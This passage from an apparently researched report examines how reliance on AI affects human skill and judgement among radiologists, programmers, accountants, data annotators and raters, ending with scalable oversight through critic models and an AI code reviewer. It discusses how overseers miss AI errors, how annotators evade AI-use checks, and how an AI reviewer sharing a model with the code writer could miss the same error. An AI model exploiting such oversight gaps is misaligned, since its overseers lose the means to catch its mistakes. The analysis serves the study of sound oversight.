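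Showing radiologists which areas of an image influenced the AI's answer may help them reject wrong suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases (41.7% for the least experienced pair and 30.0% for the most experienced). When the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its answer, the overall rate fell to 17.8%. However, the radiologists did the heatmap readings last, after seeing the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Dratsch's simulated system also displayed a heatmap, and accuracy still fell sharply.

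RSNA's press release suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. That could backfire if users expect more blame for overruling the AI than for following it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to order a follow-up for a finding they doubted.

Another common proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This gave little protection in Milan, where radiologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases they had first read alone. Recording first answers would still let a hospital or an AI developer track how well people judge without help and see whether their skill is declining.

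## Programmers and office workers who use AI assistants

Programmers now routinely judge AI output at work. An assistant proposes a change to a program, and the programmer accepts, corrects or rejects it. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes at least three-quarters of new code, so engineers have far more code to check than to write. AI developers also hire programmers and other professionals to label outputs in their own fields. These workers are therefore more relevant than pilots or drivers to the third step of the argument, that the people who lose skill are the ones who judge AI.

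The best measurements of how well programmers and office workers perform without AI come from experiments that lasted little more than an hour. Evidence about years of use comes mostly from interviews and surveys, in which people describe their own skills but are not tested.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant helps them with unfamiliar code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the trial as its own research. The 52 participants were software engineers, mostly junior, who had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that switch between tasks while one is waiting.

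After a short warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

The engineers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why. Anthropic says the quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to oversee code that AI has written. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, and several spent up to 11 minutes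 writing questions to the assistant.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including mistakes in how they used Trio, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think these engineers learned to debug by working through the errors. This is a sensible guess, but the trial can't confirm it because it did not vary how many errors people met.

The trial measured failure to learn, within minutes of the task, rather than deskilling, because the engineers had no skill with Trio to lose. Those who used AI might have caught up after a few weeks with the library, and the result doesn't suggest that they became worse at debugging the Python they already knew. But it does suggest how a team could end up with weak reviewers without anyone losing a skill. If the team adopts a new library with AI's help and the program works, the engineers who must approve later changes to it may never have learned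 to recognize mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
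| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

*Results from Anthropic's account of the trial.*

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69% on the quiz, about the same as the engineers without AI. The 12 who relied on it to do the work averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, and the 86% comes from two people. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood this style of programming may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The four who left their debugging to the assistant were the slowest and scored the lowest.

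A better test would randomly assign people to different kinds of help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics that did this. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but exam grades 17% lower once the AI was removed. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, but without the lower exam grades. This is firmer evidence that the kind of help matters, although the students were also learning something new.

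### Taking the assistant away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help changed how people did afterwards without it. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online platform. Two of the trials used fractions, a skill most adults learned long ago, and one used reading comprehension.

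In the first fractions trial, one group worked on 12 problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and the group worked on three more problems alone. A control group worked on all 15 without help. Both groups could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

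| Trial and people analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Average results on the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, from Liu and colleagues.*

The gaps in solving, in the order of the table, were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The gaps in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42. All were statistically significant except the skipping gap in the second fractions trial.

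The first trial exaggerates the effect. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The remaining control group was therefore probably stronger to begin with. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The second trial gives the better estimate for fractions, a small effect with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations.

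The evidence that AI users gave up more easily is mixed, although the paper's title puts persistence first. The reading trial supports it, but the difference in the better of the two fractions trials could be due to chance. Even if the AI users had solved every extra problem they skipped, only about half of the gap in each trial would have closed. The rest came from wrong answers.

People don't forget how to do fractions in 10 to 15 minutes, so these trials probably did not measure deskilling either. Participants may have given wrong answers because they made less effort, which may also explain the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, working alone feels harder. Another possibility is that the control group improved. Its members had just worked through similar problems by hand and were shown the correct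 solution after every mistake, while anyone who copied answers had missed this practice. In the second fractions trial, the control group did as well on the hard problems at the end as on the easy ones at the start, which is consistent with improvement through practice.

In the second fractions trial, too, results varied with how people used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and the 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. The groups had performed similarly on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems. Because people chose how to use the assistant, the groups may have differed in motivation in ways the test could not measure.

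Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Even a brief effect could matter to a reviewer who uses AI for most of the morning and then reaches a difficult item that the AI can't help with. But a programmer who will have to fix a faulty program next week has more reason to persist than an online participant who is paid a flat fee.

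### Accountants who lost their software

For the effects of years of use, the most detailed case is an accounting firm in Finland. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied what happened after the firm withdrew a program that its accountants had used from 2008 to 2015. (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, had put the period at over a decade, but the later article, based on more interviews, gives it as seven years.)

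The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over time. Finnish companies can record this loss differently in their accounts and in their tax returns, and the two sets of figures diverge unless somebody keeps reconciling them. The program did the calculations, accounted for changes in the law and produced a report that matched the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

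The accountants were still legally responsible for the figures, but they largely stopped checking them. One described copying the program's text into her replies to the tax office. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One accountant attended training sessions for the team and reported back, but a colleague recalled not paying attention because the program would handle any new rule.

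In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been reconciling the depreciation figures, because the accountants had not realised that this needed doing or that the old program had done it. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the accounts. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the old program's report.

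The 2018 paper distinguishes two accountants much as the translation example distinguishes Ana from Ben. One had handled fixed assets by hand before the program arrived and had lost the ability, while the other had never done that work, so she had never had the skill. They made the same kind of mistake for different reasons, and an employer could not have told the two cases apart from the mistakes alone.

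Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not test anyone's skills. When they wrote the 2018 paper, they had found only three people who had worked with both systems. The accountants had pleaded for the automatic functions to be added to the new system, so they had a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The rules also changed so often that an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would still have needed to catch up. The strongest evidence is therefore that errors in accounts prepared by experienced professionals went unnoticed for months, until outsiders pointed them out.

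The accountants did recover their skills, but it took a long time. They studied the tax rules, worked out the old program's logic from its past reports, and went to training that managers had now made compulsory. By mid-2017, according to the researchers, their skills were clearly improving.

The researchers explain the decline as a loop. The program made the work easier, so the accountants trusted it and paid less attention. Their skills weakened as a result, and they needed the program more. Managers had no reason to intervene because the results were good. The program followed fixed rules and almost never made a mistake, unlike today's AI assistants, whose errors give users some reason to stay alert.

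Suppose an AI developer had hired these accountants in 2014 to grade tax reports written by a language model. Some of them could not have explained how the figures in a correct report were calculated, even though they had the right job title, years of experience and a record of accurate returns.

### What Anthropic's staff say about supervising Claude

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some of these people help train Claude, so a decline in their skills could affect an AI system even if no outside raters were hired. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, and 55% used it every day for debugging. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

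Several Anthropic employees worried about the practice they were losing. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault alone reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but learns how the whole system works along the way. With Claude, the engineer goes straight to the fault and misses that practice. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise AI but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried less about losing coding skills than about being unable to use AI safely without them.

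The coding trial gives this worry some support, since it found the largest gap in debugging, a task most of the staff give to Claude daily. But the trial studied junior engineers learning something new. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they mostly used AI when the right answer was already familiar from years of doing the work "the hard way", and would be more concerned if they were earlier in their career.

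Other employees did not see a problem. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes people will one day go back to coding by hand, which this engineer did not expect. Several compared AI to earlier changes in programming. Most programmers today let their programming languages manage the computer's memory, and few regret it.

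These replies are persuasive about writing code but weaker about checking it. A programmer can stop thinking about memory because the language handles it reliably. But an assistant that turns a vague request into a program has to guess what the person wanted, and somebody has to notice when it guesses wrong. Automated tests can catch some of these errors, but someone must decide what the tests should check.

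The survey can't show how much skill anyone lost. Responses were not anonymous, and employees might have wanted to speak well of their company's product. That wish would not explain their worries about losing skills, but people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who responded. Some staff occasionally do a task without Claude to maintain their skills, but nobody has measured whether this works. The answers also date from a time when staff made most design decisions themselves, so staff may practise less now.

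People can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. A slow change in skill should be harder to notice than how long a task took, so engineers' impressions of whether their skills have declined are weak evidence.

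### Broader skills or broader reach

Many of the same employees said that AI had widened the range of work they could do. Back-end engineers were building user interfaces, and staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. If people gain some skills while their other skills weaken, their judgement could improve or worsen overall.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers about such gains in August 2026. They invited 4,000 and analysed answers from 331. In 45% of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort. For example, one developer who had never had time to learn the tools for building web pages now helped build them. A further 12.4% described new kinds of work, mostly directing AI agents and setting standards for them.

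The survey included an optional question about whether developers could now do anything because of AI that they couldn't do before. Those with nothing to report may have left it blank. The survey had no question about what developers could no longer do, so its results don't show how gains compare with losses.

Most of the survey answers concern what developers can do while using an AI assistant. Choudhuri and colleagues write that developers first gain "reach, which is not yet understanding". Some developers did describe learning. One had AI set exercises and challenges, and others said they could understand an unfamiliar program within hours. But the survey had no test to distinguish developers who had learned from those who could only produce more.

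The difference matters most for review. One Microsoft developer said that AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code and that the team now acted as "a protective layer". Its members can protect the product only if they can recognise bad code. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for someone who keeps approving work they can no longer follow. Another developer described the early stage of this, fearing that more of the AI's mistakes would slip through as their own knowledge of the field went stale.

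Measurements of what people can do without AI are less gloomy than these fears. Yao describes three cases in which people seem to have learned from it:

- Call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.
- In a three-month trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or badly.
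- Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

These results count against any general claim that assistance erodes skill, and they may help show when it doesn't. A chess computer takes the place of an opponent, so the player still has to find every move. The senior lawyers already knew what a good patent application looked like and could compare the AI's drafts with it. The researchers interpreted the spread in the junior lawyers' scores as a sign that AI may have taught some of them and done the work for others.

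Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 to look for the same split. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed more of this pattern improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on the pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

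Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had also competed in two international contests that ban AI and are supervised in person. Among newer users who reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this to mean that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who let it do their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better.

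That interpretation fits the coding trial, but the data allow others. Someone who plans carefully before submitting would also have fewer failed attempts, with or without AI. Codeforces ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because the site's contests are unsupervised and people can use AI in them. The slowdown is also small, less than one would expect if AI had stopped most of these programmers from learning.

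A company recruiting raters may find that a developer who learned to build web pages with AI's help and one who only had AI build them have equally good portfolios. It could tell which to hire by asking both to find the faults in an unfamiliar page, under supervision and without an assistant.

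## Annotators who use AI or see its suggestions

A rater who passes such a test may still hand the work to a chatbot once hired. In other projects, the employer supplies an AI's suggestions and asks people to review them. In both cases, the developer pays for human judgement and gets labels that partly repeat a model's. This is relevant to the last two steps of the argument, in which errors enter people's judgements and then survive quality control. Copying an AI's answer doesn't show deskilling, because the annotator may still be able to judge without it. Researchers have measured the effect on labels but have not tested whether the annotators lost skill.

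### Who labels, and for how much

AI companies get many of their labels from contractors hired through intermediaries such as Mercor and Outlier. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that projects for OpenAI can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Some read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, checking, for example, whether they flatter the user too much. Others are professionals looking for extra income. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who rated chatbot answers for Outlier, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. Researchers and some companies instead use crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where many people do short online tasks for a small payment each.

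In a survey published by CWA, the US communications workers' union, data workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% earned anything for that time. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Experts are paid more but face similar conditions. A contributor to Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* answered an advertisement for $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25, and the contributor earned nothing for a question the model solved quickly.

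Annotators on these terms can earn more, or worry less, by using a chatbot. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that New Scientist interviewed several who did. "Carol" was terrified of losing her income, so she first had a chatbot check her work against the project's guidelines. After that, it was easier to run everything through one. "Alice" felt no guilt about using a chatbot and blamed low pay and projects that end without warning. Carol may be losing practice at the judgements she is paid to make, much as the Finnish accountants did, but nobody has tested how well annotators like her work without AI.

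A company may not know who is labelling its data, because that person may not be the one who passed the entry test. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training work, which pays far less in poorer countries.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many MTurk workers were using ChatGPT about six months after its release. They paid workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a language model. The instructions did not mention AI. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

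General-purpose AI detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and some by ChatGPT. It correctly classified about 99% of the examples held out of its training. As a separate check, the researchers recorded workers' keystrokes, including copying and pasting. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written.

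An estimated 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. The higher figure (21 of 46) counts every summary that the classifier gave a more than 50% chance of being AI-written, and the lower one (15 of 46) counts only those it gave at least a 98% chance. This range reflects only the choice of threshold. The sample size adds more uncertainty, and the 95% intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

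In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a follow-up run on Prolific that July, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI for the same task. They then randomly assigned 720 more workers to different instructions and obstacles meant to reduce AI use. Among workers given neither, an estimated 27.6% used AI. Asking workers to write "in your own words" made no clear difference, and explicitly asking them not to use AI reduced the estimate only to 24.0%. Combining the explicit request with an obstacle, either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste, reduced it to about 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 who had left clear traces of AI use admitted it.

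The AI-written summaries were better in one respect, since they kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms while the human ones kept 31%. They were also more alike. Among the summaries that seemed human, those by people told not to use AI kept fewer key terms than the others. Banning AI can therefore make the data slightly worse as well as more human. A developer who only wants good summaries may not mind AI help, but one who wants people's independent opinions of a model won't get them if annotators use AI.

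### Covert use in 2025 and 2026

Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They suspected AI use if someone copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, using the same five-minute survey and entry requirements on both. Around 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so they may have been working together. The Prolific figure is far below the one from 2023, but this doesn't show that AI use fell, because giving an opinion about drones takes less effort than summarising a medical paper.

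Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no use. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now worthless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers, 58 of them to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses, and six of those had left them in the data without marking them. Many treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. That would catch careless workers, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were no faster than anyone else. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance.

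For contractors who work on commercial models, there are only reports of dismissals, which don't show how common AI use is because nobody knows how many users were not caught. Two of the three OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed about the rules said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The people who review contractors' work look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously quick answers. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which an internal document describes as unreliable. Alice told New Scientist that only the most careless contractors are caught, because anyone can instruct a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

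Annotators can also produce bad labels without AI. Another contractor told Cox that they chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one, hoping to sabotage the model.

All these estimates concern written text. A preference label is a click, so there is no style to recognise and nothing to paste, and no known study has measured how often raters ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which people labelled posts about well-being, describes three precautions against AI use: telling participants not to use it, blocking AI agents that operate a web browser, and discarding labels for any post whose text a participant had selected and copied. Participants could still get around these by photographing the screen and giving the image to a chatbot.

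Hidden gold-label items catch inattentive people, but an annotator who sends everything to a chatbot will pass whenever the chatbot answers correctly. Xu and Malkin's survey included a simple comprehension question that three commercial chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Someone who also gave the chatbot the comprehension question would have passed. A developer could make people who use a chatbot for everything easier to spot by including gold items that popular models are known to get wrong.

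### When the employer provides the suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see AI suggestions openly. In their preregistered experiment, 410 annotators recruited on Prolific produced over 7,000 annotations. Most of the material came from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators read 200 excerpts and chose from 20 labels, such as "getting back to normal" as a reason to be vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

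One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. The first of these saw a plain list, the second saw a list identified as coming from AI, and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tried the plain list with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and with a second set of conversations from Boston.

They had expected the suggestions to save time. In the New York experiments, annotators without help averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while the groups with suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time, but nothing indicates that they worked faster. The assisted annotators did report more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community.

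When annotators worked without help, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by a majority of them. When they could see its suggestions, the figure was 81 to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to between 28 and 38%, and was highest when the suggested labels were already highlighted on the form. Employers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data. Here agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most annotators copied from the model.

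Some of these shifts would change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators applied the label "basing decisions on data" to only four excerpts, and "getting back to normal" four times as often. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied each label to 19 excerpts.

Each annotator also answered two hidden check questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial run. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between those who had suggestions and those who didn't. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic reassurance that people still understood the task. It also shows that easy check questions can miss a large change in the other labels.

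The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. It is hard to keep 20 labels in mind, and a suggestion may remind an annotator of one they would have accepted anyway. Unaided annotators had only poor or moderate agreement with one another, and there was no independent right answer to check the labels against. The annotators were also not subject experts. Experts might reject more of the suggestions, as experienced radiologists often do.

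### A higher score for the same model

Whatever their quality, such labels are unsuitable for testing the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct labels that the model found. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

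In an invented example, a model applies a label to 20 excerpts. Unaided annotators apply it to 10, including 6 of the model's 20. Measured against their labels, the model's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 is 0.40. Other annotators, who see the model's suggestions, apply the label to 18 excerpts, including 15 of the model's 20. Measured against these labels, the same model output has a precision of 15/20, a recall of 15/18 and an F1 of 0.79.

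| Label in the New York conversations | GPT-4's F1 against unaided annotators | GPT-4's F1 against annotators who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Community organisations: health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Community organisations: trust and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Mistrust or scepticism of vaccines | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
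| Discussion of the future after the pandemic | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

*Selected results from Schroeder and colleagues, who used a weighted version of F1.*

The largest rise was 0.56, for health education and support. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the researchers tested it against people who had seen its suggestions. A more accurate model's score would have less room to rise, but it would still depend partly on the model's own suggestions. Using a second model as the judge would not have solved this, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people.

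Only the group without suggestions reveals the inflation, which is a good reason to have people label a separate sample of excerpts without AI. The sample need not be large. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated many social-science analyses with labels made by language models and reached wrong statistical conclusions in 31 to 50% of cases. As few as 100 human annotations protected against false positives better than elaborate corrections to the models' labels did. The study supports this safeguard only indirectly, because it compared human labels with a model's labels, not with labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions. The annotators must also work without AI, because labels from people secretly using a chatbot would bring the model's errors back. A developer that can closely supervise only part of its labelling should supervise this sample.

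### Recording a judgement before the suggestion

Developers who want AI suggestions for some purposes can still have people label each item first. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this when labelling short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. Annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered a model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The expert also audited random items, which is important because mistakes that the annotator and the model share don't show up as disagreements.

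Gao and colleagues did not compare this procedure with showing the suggestions first, so they did not measure its benefit. GPT-4o had also helped draft the detailed labelling guidelines, and the way it described the categories may have influenced the annotators. Since people may abandon a correct first judgement, as the radiologists in Milan did, the developer should keep the first answer even after the annotator revises it.

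### Preferences without firm foundations

Preference labels can be fragile even when no AI has influenced the rater and the rater has lost no skill. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to each judge 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public preference dataset released by Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only the chosen response. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead.

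Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Many then justified a choice they had not made. One participant had preferred an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Ordinary labelling software doesn't swap people's answers, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Some participants may have noticed swaps and kept quiet. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine people who had not objected to any but described the swapping when questioned at the end. Participants also could no longer see the other response to compare the two. The experiment does show that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence that the label reflects a considered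 preference. Developers who ask for explanations as a quality check may get fluent reasons for either answer.

Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and layout of the question can affect the result. The swap experiment didn't vary wording or layout, but Wu cites other work in which simple changes to wording or display shifted raters' choices. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people who had accepted a swapped choice tended to favour that face later. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while random choices would agree about half the time. Such weak agreement may reflect hurried work, different tastes or pairs that were nearly equal in quality. A developer that saw similar agreement among its own raters could easily mistake it for a decline in their skill.

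Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same person about the same pair again later, with the order reversed. Someone with a stable but unusual taste should give the same answer twice, whereas someone guessing or reacting to the layout often would not. Wu recommends similar consistency checks but did not test them. Such checks can't detect covert AI use, because a rater who sends the pair to the same chatbot both times may look more consistent than one who thinks about it each time.

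## Raters given AI help to check model outputs

Annotators who see a model's suggestions tend to repeat them, but AI developers sometimes deliberately give raters AI help because some outputs are too hard for people to judge alone. A rater may not know a subject well enough to notice a mistake, or may need an hour to check a claim that a model wrote in a second. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, is the use of AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not otherwise assess. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind expects supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so it does not plan to rely on people alone to supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

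AI help could make up for lost skill, because a rater who can no longer find a mistake may still recognise one that an AI points out. It could also lead raters to accept the AI's errors, or take away the practice that keeps them competent. The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind's experiments on fact-checking. In these experiments, some kinds of help made raters more accurate and others misled them, and the effects changed as the raters gained experience.

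### OpenAI's critic models

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to a human's in 63% of cases. The models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they did not know some of the Python libraries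 and some bugs were very hard to spot. These results do not suggest that the reviewers had lost skills.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its comments, deleting some and adding others, wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

The critic also found errors that had survived a first human check. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless", and asked people to recheck those where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they marked down only 6%. Part of this gap must arise because the critic had already selected suspicious answers, though that selection is itself useful.

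McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better critiques lead to a better model after training, because they considered it too expensive to train separate models with and without critiques. They warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels. OpenAI said at the time that it was starting to use critic models in its RLHF work, according to Tom's Guide's *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*.

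By late 2025 an AI reviewer checked every proposed code change inside OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that the reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. They tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

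Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team might treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Tuning the reviewer to comment less makes a lack of comments weaker evidence of safety. The reviewer also shares an underlying model with the system that writes much of the code, so both could overlook the same error. For training, OpenAI instead uses separate automated checks tuned to catch as many mistakes as possible.

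### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

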